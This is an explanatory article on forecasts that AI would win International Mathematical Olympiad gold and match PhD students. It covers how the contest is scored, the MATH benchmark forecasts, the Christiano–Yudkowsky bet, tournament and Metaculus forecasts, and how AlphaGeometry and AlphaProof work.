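# Forecasts that language models would win olympiad gold and match PhD students before 2026, and what the results say about transferable reasoning

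## The Olympiad, the PhD comparison and the two kinds of system

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. Since 2021 forecasters have given probabilities and dates for an AI system scoring enough points for a gold medal. Other forecasts concern when language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, would answer research questions as well as PhD students do in their own subjects. General language models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, sooner than most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 had implied. Whether they have reached the PhD milestone depends on what counts as a research question.

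Most people who follow these forecasts want to know whether a machine that can reason through olympiad problems can also reason through problems in other fields.

### How the contest works

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959, and more than 110 take part now. Each country sends up to six students, all under 20 and none yet at university. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and no calculators. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, and every solution needs a complete proof. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

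The host country appoints coordinators, who go through each script with the student's team leader and negotiate a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the chief coordinator and then, if necessary, to the Jury, which consists of the team leaders. Few disputes get that far. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and has worked as a coordinator, recalls a year in which nobody on his problem had to consider taking a dispute to the Jury.

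The mark needed for gold varies because the Jury votes on the medal boundaries each year after the marking is over. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that medals go to at most half of the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and that gold, silver and bronze should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one sixth of that half, or one twelfth of all contestants, which is why Google DeepMind (2025) puts the share at about 8%. Since 2015, the Jury has voted using charts that show how many medals each option would give but hide the scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own students.

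The gold cutoff therefore varies with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. It was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, and 29 again in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 in 2024, one point short of gold, but the same score would have beaten the 2021 cutoff by four. A forecaster who gives a probability of gold in a particular year is partly predicting how hard that year's paper will be.

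The organisers intend the problems to get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day ends with its hardest problem. The 2026 marks roughly follow this order. The table lists the problems in the same order and gives each team's total out of 42 on each one. The top row comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), the British row is the sum of the six students' marks, and the bottom row comes from the Olympiad's page for a mid-table team.

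| Team in 2026 | P1 | P4 | P2 | P5 | P3 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th place | 42 | 40 | 24 | 37 | 10 | 16 |
| United Kingdom, equal 8th | 42 | 42 | 19 | 41 | 8 | 11 |
| 57th place | 39 | 32 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Problem 2 turned out harder than problem 5, but almost everybody got stuck on problems 3 and 6. A student can win gold without solving either, as one British contestant did in 2026 with full marks on the other four, no points on problem 3 and one point on problem 6.

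Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the difficulty of those two problems to abstraction, creativity and depth: the solver has to find a general truth behind the particular case, come up with something new, and carry a long argument through without a mistake. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) is often used as a finer measure. It rates problems in steps of 5 up to 50, with 25 for a problem that fits comfortably as a 2 or 5. The ratings are one man's judgement, though a well-respected one. On this scale the 2025 IMO was lopsided, with five problems at 25 or below and one at 50.

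### Two problems and their proofs

The opening problem of the first IMO asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms whatever natural number n is. Trying values gives 25/17, 46/31, 67/45, and none of them cancels, but no number of examples settles the matter for all n. The solution in Scholes (1998), in *IMO 1959*, is one line:

3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1

Any whole number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 1. That number must therefore be 1, so the fraction cannot be simplified. The main step is finding the multipliers 3 and 2, which eliminate n.

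Problems have grown harder since. Problem 1 of 2026 starts with 2026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1 (Chen, 2026, *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*). A move replaces two numbers greater than 1 with their greatest common divisor and their least common multiple divided by that divisor. So 4 and 6 become 2 and 6, while 4 and 9 become 1 and 36. Contestants had to prove, among other things, that the moves always come to an end and leave exactly one number greater than 1.

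The proof relies on the product of all the numbers on the board, which never increases. If m and n share a factor greater than 1, the move shrinks the product (for 4 and 6, their product falls from 24 to 12). Otherwise the product stays the same, but a new 1 appears, and a 1 can never take part in another move. The product can't shrink forever and the board can't hold more than 2026 ones, so the moves must stop. They stop only when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 remain, and since every move leaves at least one such number, exactly one remains. All six British students scored full marks on this problem.

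Neither problem has a final answer, but others do. In problem 3 of 2026, two players divide a stick, and contestants had to find the largest share that the first player can guarantee. When each player may mark up to n points, that share is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Someone could guess this formula from small cases and still be far from a proof. Chen describes a natural-looking strategy for the second player that many people proposed, then gives a stick on which every version of it fails. A test that checks only final answers is therefore considerably easier than the IMO, even when its problems are of the same standard.

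### Formal proof, and narrow against general systems

The proofs above are natural-language proofs, which a person reads to decide whether they hold. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Lacker (2020) put the fraction problem into Lean in about seven lines in *1959 problem 1*, and spent longer looking up the library's definition of "coprime" than solving the problem.

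A formal proof must justify even the obvious steps. In *How to apply `gcd_dvd_iff_exists`* (tsuki, 2025), a beginner working on a variant of the same problem gets Lean to accept the key identity at once, then gets stuck on the step from "this combination equals 1" to "the numbers share no factor", which a human marker would accept without proof. Because Lean checks every step, nobody has to worry about a hidden gap. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. An experienced Lean user in Lacker's thread had at first misread the 1959 problem as a claim that the fraction is a prime number.

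The choice of language has tended to go with the choice of system. A narrow solver is a system built and trained for only one kind of problem, such as olympiad geometry or formal proof. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry combined two of these, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A general model is a language model trained on text of all kinds and used for many tasks, including mathematics. A reasoning model is a general model that has also been trained to write out long chains of working before it answers, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful attempts.

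The boundary between the two kinds of system is blurred in practice. *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025) summarises OpenAI's account of its 2025 system as a model with no particular focus on the IMO that worked without Lean, code or the internet. Google's 2025 system was also a general model, but according to the company's statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it was given a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on approaching the IMO.

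A scaffold is a program that calls a model many times, checks its drafts and picks an answer. Epoch AI describes one from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, then judges them against each other in a knockout tournament to choose one. This takes ten to a hundred times the computation of a single attempt, and the testers say it helps a lot. Two reported results for the same model may therefore reflect quite different amounts of computation.

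Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The 1959 problem is useless as a test today because its solution has been in books for decades and online since 1998, so a model that produces the identity may have simply memorized it. The IMO is valuable as a test because it has six new problems each July. This lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, since a new problem can still closely resemble an old one.

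Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves a system's performance on another kind it was not trained for. It is difficult to establish because a general model that does well on both olympiad problems and chemistry questions may have been trained on both. To detect transfer, an experimenter could give extra olympiad training to one of two copies of a model, then compare their chemistry results. A narrow geometry solver can't process chemistry questions, so its success is relevant to other fields only if someone can reuse its method there.

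### What "PhD level" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different achievements, and a model may manage one long before another.

The most modest way to match PhD students is to answer exam questions that PhD holders have written. The writer knows the answer, the question fits on a page, and a marker checks the response against a key. Such questions can be extremely hard, but someone has already worked out that they have an answer.

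Solving a well-posed research problem is different because nobody has the answer yet. A supervisor might give a student a conjecture and ask for a proof or a counterexample. The student doesn't know whether a week or three years will be enough, or whether the field's methods are sufficient. Still, the goal is fixed, and experts would recognise a solution.

To carry out a research project, a doctoral student has to find a question worth asking, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, abandon unproductive lines of work, and persuade sceptical colleagues that the result matters. This takes months or years, and there is no answer key to check the work against.

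An olympiad problem is much more like an exam question than a research project. Other people posed it, they know it has a solution, and a strong student can finish it in an afternoon. It does require a full proof, which most exams don't. The comparison with PhD students should also specify their field and the time and resources they are given. A biology PhD student is far easier to match on physics questions than a physicist, and either will do better with a day and a library than with ten minutes and a pencil.

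### Probabilities, dates and prices

Forecasts of these milestones come in several forms. The easiest to check is a probability by a date. Suppose, for example, that in 2022 Anna gives a 20% chance that an AI system will score IMO gold by the end of 2025. Ben instead gives a median date of the end of 2029, so he thinks the event is as likely to come before then as after. We can't tell from his median alone how likely he thought gold was by the end of 2025. He may have put it at 3% if he was fairly sure of the date, or 25% if he was very unsure. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell a share that pays one dollar if the event happens. Observers read a price of 15 cents as a probability of about 15%, though this reading is rougher when there are few traders or they use play money.

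Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Anna's 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if a model wins gold in time and 0.2² = 0.04 if none does. The log score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Anna scores 2.32 bits in the first case and 0.32 bits in the second.

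| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% for an event that then happens raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log score. A forecast of 0% for that event gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

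Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Anna believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. But one event is weak evidence about a forecaster. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a bad score on a single question may be bad luck.

### Why one event settles some questions and not others

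Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it resolves yes or no. If two questions about an AI winning olympiad gold have different criteria, the same result can resolve one as yes and the other as no.

A closed general model that writes its proofs in English could score a perfect 42 at the IMO and still win neither of two public challenges for AI. The rules proposed for the IMO Grand Challenge require proofs written in Lean, each of which Lean's core checker must verify within ten minutes. The system must be open-source and public before the first day of the contest, and it must work without internet access and within the students' time limits. It gets no partial credit, so each problem earns seven points or none. With a cutoff of 29, the AI would need five complete solutions, while a student could qualify with four and a single point on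 another problem. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in November 2023, by contrast requires the AI to read the problems in the same form as the students and write solutions that a human panel can grade. Entrants must also share their work publicly.

The wording of a market matters just as much. Once the 2025 cutoff was known, the page for *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, listed related questions with very different probabilities. One on whether AI would get both a gold and a lesser medal by the end of the year was at 93%, while one on whether a publicly available language model would reach gold before 2026 was at 12%. Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff will the best 2026 IMO AI get?* listed a market on gold for a model published before the 2025 contest, at 6%. Besides the mathematical result, the 12% market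 required public access to the model, and the 6% market required publication before the contest.

A time limit of four and a half hours also restricts a student more than a company that can run thousands of attempts in parallel, and the Grand Challenge proposal did not cap computing power. Requiring the system to be final before the contest starts prevents its makers from adjusting the model after seeing the problems.

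Whether a result counts as gold can also depend on who grades it. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored its 2024 solutions under the IMO's rules. In 2025, three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, Scientific American reported, while the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. Both 2025 results would count under a forecasting question that allows any credible grading, but only Google's would count if the question required the IMO's own graders.

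## The first forecasts, 2021 and 2022

The first people to make numerical forecasts about olympiad gold had very little evidence to use. Few researchers worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and language models were failing at mathematics far below olympiad level. The first forecasts that anyone could check against results were about an easier test.

### The MATH benchmark

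In March 2021, researchers at UC Berkeley released MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) made from high school competition problems. It has 12,500 problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty (Clark, 2021, *Import AI 240*). A model has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list, but it doesn't have to prove anything. Alexander Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's olympiad system, estimated that top humans need about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem, in a thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

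The best model score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, while a Berkeley PhD student got about 75% and an IMO gold medallist about 90%. Clark presented MATH as an area where making models bigger didn't help. At least one person told the Berkeley group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of how quickly models would improve on it. The contest opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, on MATH and three other benchmarks. The others were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level, and two computer vision benchmarks.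 Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 per forecaster.

The rules, which Steinhardt repeated in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), were lenient. A model could write out its working before answering, and its makers could train it on anything except the test questions. An unreleased model counted if its makers reported the score in a paper or through a laboratory's official channels.

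The forecasters' central estimates for accuracy on MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found this rise startlingly steep. He had expected the problems to stay hard for some time, and said that a model solving more than half of them would impress him.

On 30 June 2022, the deadline for the first forecast, Google published a score of 50.3%. In ten months, models had come within two points of the level that the forecasters expected in 2025. Google's model, Minerva, was a version of its language model PaLM with further training on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. It wrote out its working, tried each problem many times and gave the answer it reached most often.

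| Benchmark, June 2022 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted.

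Poor pay and the limits of Hypermind's software don't explain much of the forecasters' miss on MATH. The software restricted how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who took part, hadn't reached that limit on his 2022 forecast. He thought it 90% likely that the result would have landed above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, four years later, with no restriction on the forecast's shape. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

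Scores had jumped like this before. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Hardly anyone had tried to build a model for MATH by mid-2021, so a low score was weak evidence that the problems were too hard for language models. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it would have justified much wider intervals.

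The updated forecasts for the second year were better. By June 2023 the best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 given extra mathematics training, while the 2021 forecast for that date had been 21%. Steinhardt had registered new forecasts in July 2022, and the result fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had also updated, got MATH roughly right but badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running.

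Steinhardt also tried to explain the gain on MATH. He guessed that about 11 points came from a larger and better-trained model, and about 8 from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had listed most of these sources a year earlier, but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

In 2021, Steinhardt also had Wei, then one of his PhD students, make a forecast. Wei predicted that the best model would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. This is a predicted score, so it isn't comparable with the probabilities of gold below. Minerva passed 30% three years early. Wei remained cautious. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalled that a colleague asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would get IMO gold, and that he thought 2025 was really unlikely.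 His interviewer remembered seeing IMO gold on the slides when Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, sought investment in 2021, and thinking that it seemed far away.

### The Christiano and Yudkowsky bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, had argued for years about whether AI would progress smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they tried to find a prediction that would test their views within a few years, which was surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before AI ended the world. AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) seemed more likely on Yudkowsky's view.

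Christiano first gave a 4% chance of gold by 2025. After looking at past papers and medal thresholds, he raised this to 8%, and gave a 4% chance of a system solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%. He originally meant the IMO Grand Challenge, but then saw that it required open-source code. He objected that such a requirement could make the prediction false even if the technical capability existed, so he restated his forecast as a chance of more than 16% that the capability would exist by the end of 2025.

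In February 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved problems from the AMC 12 and AIME, two American contests that come before the olympiad. The announcement prompted Christiano (2022) to write down the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits.

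Christiano, who had competed at the IMO himself in 2008, reasoned from the kinds of problem that a machine might solve. He expected that a determined team could solve most olympiad geometry without any AI at all, even where a student needs a flash of insight. A program can turn a diagram into equations and grind through them. He thought the same of inequalities in three variables. For example, to prove that a² + b² + c² is at least ab + bc + ca, it is enough to write the difference between the two sides as

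½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²]

which can't be negative because squares can't be. A computer can search for such expressions mechanically. He also expected many Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions, and many functional equations, which ask for all functions with a given property, to be easy for a machine. The hard cases were ad hoc problems, especially in combinatorics, where no standard method applies.

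Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical for good students, and 2 and 5 can sometimes be solved by brute force. In some years four complete solutions are enough for gold. A system would have four olympiads to try and needed only one paper that suited it. Christiano thought the chance of such a paper accounted for most of his 8%. He could imagine a company winning bronze one year, getting publicity, and trying again the next year in the hope of an easier paper.

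For the 4% forecast he wanted a problem that luck couldn't make easy, and he chose the rule in advance so that nobody could argue about it later. The "hardest problem" would be problem 6 unless one of two things was true:

- problem 6 was geometry, or
- problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In either case, problem 3 would replace it. The rule avoids geometry where possible and selects combinatorics over algebra, which follows from his view of which problems are hard for machines.

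One commenter objected to this rule because the people who choose olympiad problems don't try to make them hard for machines. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was a three-variable inequality that Lean could prove in one line, given a suitable search tool. Christiano accepted the point. He put the chance of such an inequality appearing in the hardest slot at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four years, and the chance that a serious effort would then solve it at 50%. Multiplied together, these give 5%, which is already more than his 4% forecast for all kinds of problems combined. He kept his forecast, but agreed that he should lose credit if a machine solved the hardest problem this way.

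Another commenter, who had won IMO silver in 2016 and sat on the jury of a harder Romanian contest, thought Christiano's figures put the probability of gold far too close to that of solving the hardest problem. He reasoned that a geometry solver would collect 14 points on a paper with two geometry problems. An easy combinatorics problem would add 7, and he thought AI would more likely than not be able to solve one by 2024, given recent progress on programming contests. One medium problem in algebra or number theory would then bring the total to 28. On the 2015 paper, such a system could have scored 35 without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6. He thought the two probabilities could be close only if the bet were limited to general problem-solving models, since a specialist system could use a separate tool for each easy type of problem.

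His objection shows a weakness in the bet as a test of reasoning, because a narrow solver built from such tools would have won it for Yudkowsky just as a general model would. Christiano admitted that gold was a noisy measure for machines, though among humans it tracks the ability to solve the hardest problems fairly well.

#### One bit

The stake was credibility, measured in bits. If an AI won gold in time, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had:

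log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI did, Christiano would gain much less, because 92% and 84% are close together:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

These are the differences between their log scores. Taken literally, they mean that a reader who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after a failure. Christiano first wrote this into the terms, then moved it to a footnote when a commenter called it far too strong. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, because each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most. He also invited Yudkowsky to raise his forecast in advance and stand to gain more. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

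One commenter gave a higher estimate of 30%, on the intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most people in deep learning would go above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. A Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 58% until a single trader, who complained that the bet would tie up his money for years, pushed it down to 40%. Traders have little reason to correct a long-range price when they could earn more on questions that settle sooner, so the early price is poor evidence of what people believed.

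#### What a loss would mean for powerful AI

Christiano also said how losing would change his other forecasts. He gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An IMO gold by 2025 would raise this to about 40%. It would also raise his chance of a hard takeoff, a sudden leap to very powerful AI, from 30% to about 50%, because the result would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models.

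These are large changes. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. The effect of no gold would have been far smaller. If gold had an 8% chance and would lift the 2040 figure to 40%, then for the forecasts to be consistent, a failure should lower it only to about 23.7%:

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% ≈ 25%

He gave perhaps a 20% chance to a bronze or silver, which wouldn't change his mind. A gold in only some of the years, without a solution to the hardest problems, would change it in the same direction but by less. This qualification turned out to matter, since OpenAI's system won its 2025 gold without solving problem 6. He also said that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had never been crowded.

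The date of a win should also matter. One commenter on the bet said he would update more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025. In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a thread about an even-money bet from early 2023, another participant said a gold in 2023 would point to transformative AI well before 2030. The even odds in that bet were far above 8% or 16%, only a year after Christiano published the terms.

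### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from large groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy on questions up to about two years ahead, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity. The tournament focused mainly on catastrophe and extinction by 2100, but participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions so that the organisers could compare early accuracy with long-range views.

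The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. The experts' figure nearly matched Christiano's, which is some support for his guess about AI academics. The superforecasters thought the event less than a third as likely as he did, but they had earned their name on forecasts that looked less than three years ahead.

The AI experts in the same tournament evidently saw a wide gap between solving short-answer problems and writing proofs. By the final stage, in the autumn of 2022, their median forecast for the best 2024 score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was 80%. Yet they gave less than a 10% chance that any system would write enough olympiad proofs to win gold a year later.

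The superforecasters started with lower forecasts. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score, because many of them hadn't noticed that result. They later raised their forecasts. In a written rationale, one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

The organisers paid participants to persuade one another as well as to forecast accurately, yet few changed their minds. Participants' accounts suggest why. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten the details. Others disliked arguing in comment threads with teammates they knew only by username. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

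That makes it risky to read 8.6% as the view of the field. Experts willing to commit so much time were hard to find, and 42% of those who joined had attended an effective altruism meetup, part of a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, their forecasts for AI were probably higher than those of colleagues who never signed up.

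According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, forecasters stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figures therefore reflect what they believed just before language models became widely known.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) on 8 March 2021, the same month MATH appeared. Anyone with an account could forecast a date, rather than a probability, and revise it until the question closed.

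Like the Grand Challenge, it asked for an open-source system, so its median is hard to compare with the other forecasts. Someone who expected a private company to win gold in 2025 and an open-source project to follow two years later should have answered 2027. The median therefore includes both the time until the capability would exist and an unknown delay before anyone published it.

In the summer of 2022, readers discussing Minerva's result noted that the median forecast for the event had moved from about 2032, ten years away, to about 2029, seven years away. One of them, a mathematician, was surprised that it had moved so little and wondered whether too few people were forecasting for the median to be informative.

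By October 2024, after Google DeepMind's silver-medal score, the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2026, based on 281 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to October 2028. A little later, with 286 forecasters, the median was 12 June 2026 and the upper quartile had moved up to June 2028. The median was now about three years earlier than it had been in the summer of 2022.

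In early July 2025, days before the olympiad, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed related questions whose forecasts varied with the wording. The median date was 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026, more than five months later, for an open-source AI. Then two closed systems reached gold. In August, with 296 forecasters, the open-source median was 15 August 2026, nearly two months later than before the contest. The exact day means little because the contest is held each July, but forecasters evidently had not taken gold by a closed model as a sign that an open-source one would soon follow.

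## Systems built for olympiad problems, 2023 to July 2024

In 2022 Paul Christiano expected that a determined team could automate most olympiad geometry. Google DeepMind did much of this with AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024. Six months later it tested an improved version on the 2024 IMO problems, together with AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Both systems are narrow solvers, although each contains a language model.

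### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop between two programs. A deduction engine derives every fact it can from the diagram. If the statement it has to prove isn't among them, a language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again.

One simple problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine cannot prove this from the triangle as given. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

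The engine combines geometric rules of the form "if X then Y" with algebra. An angle is the difference between the directions of two lines, so two equal angles give a linear equation in four directions. Ratios of lengths also become linear once the engine takes logarithms. The engine then eliminates variables to derive new equations. For example, a − b = b − c gives a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine usually finds all such consequences within seconds or minutes.

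Choosing a new point is harder, because there are infinitely many options. Students learn which ones tend to help by studying solved problems, but very few geometry proofs existed in machine-readable form, so the team made its own by running the engine on nearly a billion random sets of starting assumptions. For each fact the engine derived, another routine traced the proof backwards to find the smallest set of assumptions needed to prove it.

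Some of these proofs used points that aren't needed to state the result. In one example, the engine proves that the line HA is perpendicular to BC using two other points, D and E. A solver who saw only the statement would have to think of D and E. The team moved such points from the problem into the proof, which gave the language model examples of the step they wanted it to learn, adding new points. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with added points. None came from a human problem set and none matched a test problem, so contamination is not a serious worry here.

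The language model is tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. The search keeps the 512 most promising sets of added points and extends them for up to 16 rounds.

The team tested it on the 30 IMO problems set since 2000 that its geometry language could express, about three quarters of the candidates.

| Method | Solved, out of 30 |
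|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would score an estimated 25.9 on these problems, with partial marks counted as fractions of a problem (4 marks out of 7 count as 0.57). AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from 2000 and both from 2015. The US team's coach read those solutions and recommended full marks.

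Later work makes the language model's contribution, which the table seems to put at 11 problems, look less special. Wu's method turns a diagram into polynomial equations and works through them mechanically, much as Christiano had imagined. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined it with AlphaGeometry to solve 27 of the 30 problems, and also put a purely symbolic system at the level of a silver medallist. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, the same number as AlphaGeometry, and that a set of hand-designed rules for choosing points solved 28. The language model's guesses were still useful, since AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its search budget. But a good deduction engine with enough random guesses can do as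 well on this test, so the score of 25 is weak evidence of geometrical insight.

#### The second version

AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended it to cover moving points and linear equations relating angles or distances, which raised its coverage to 88%. The extended language still couldn't express solid geometry, inequalities or problems about an arbitrary number of points.

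They also made the engine over 300 times faster, cutting its average running time on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The new engine can handle two names for the same point, which allows a trick people often use. To prove that the crossing point X of two lines lies on a circle, it can define X′ as a point where the first line meets the circle, prove that X′ is also on the second line, and conclude that X and X′ are the same.

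AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches at once, using different language models, and each search can use facts that another has proved about the original diagram. It solved 42 of 50 problems, against 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The 50 problems came from 45 originals, some of which the team had to split in two. Much of its success came from the search. Of 26 problems that needed added points, the language models solved only two with their single best guesses and nine with 32 varied guesses.

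### AlphaProof

No comparable engine exists for the rest of the olympiad, where a proof may draw on almost any part of elementary mathematics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position is the list of what is known and what remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that might apply a known theorem or split a claim into cases. Lean rejects moves that don't work and confirms when nothing is left to prove.

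AlphaProof plays this game much as Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero played chess. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests moves and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore. AlphaProof loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score better. When a move splits the goal into several parts, the system must prove all of them, so it scores the position by its longest branch and favours the part that looks hardest.

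The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. To improve further, it needed to practise on many different problems, but people had written very few in Lean. The team trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate ordinary problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, many of which were alternative versions of the same problem.

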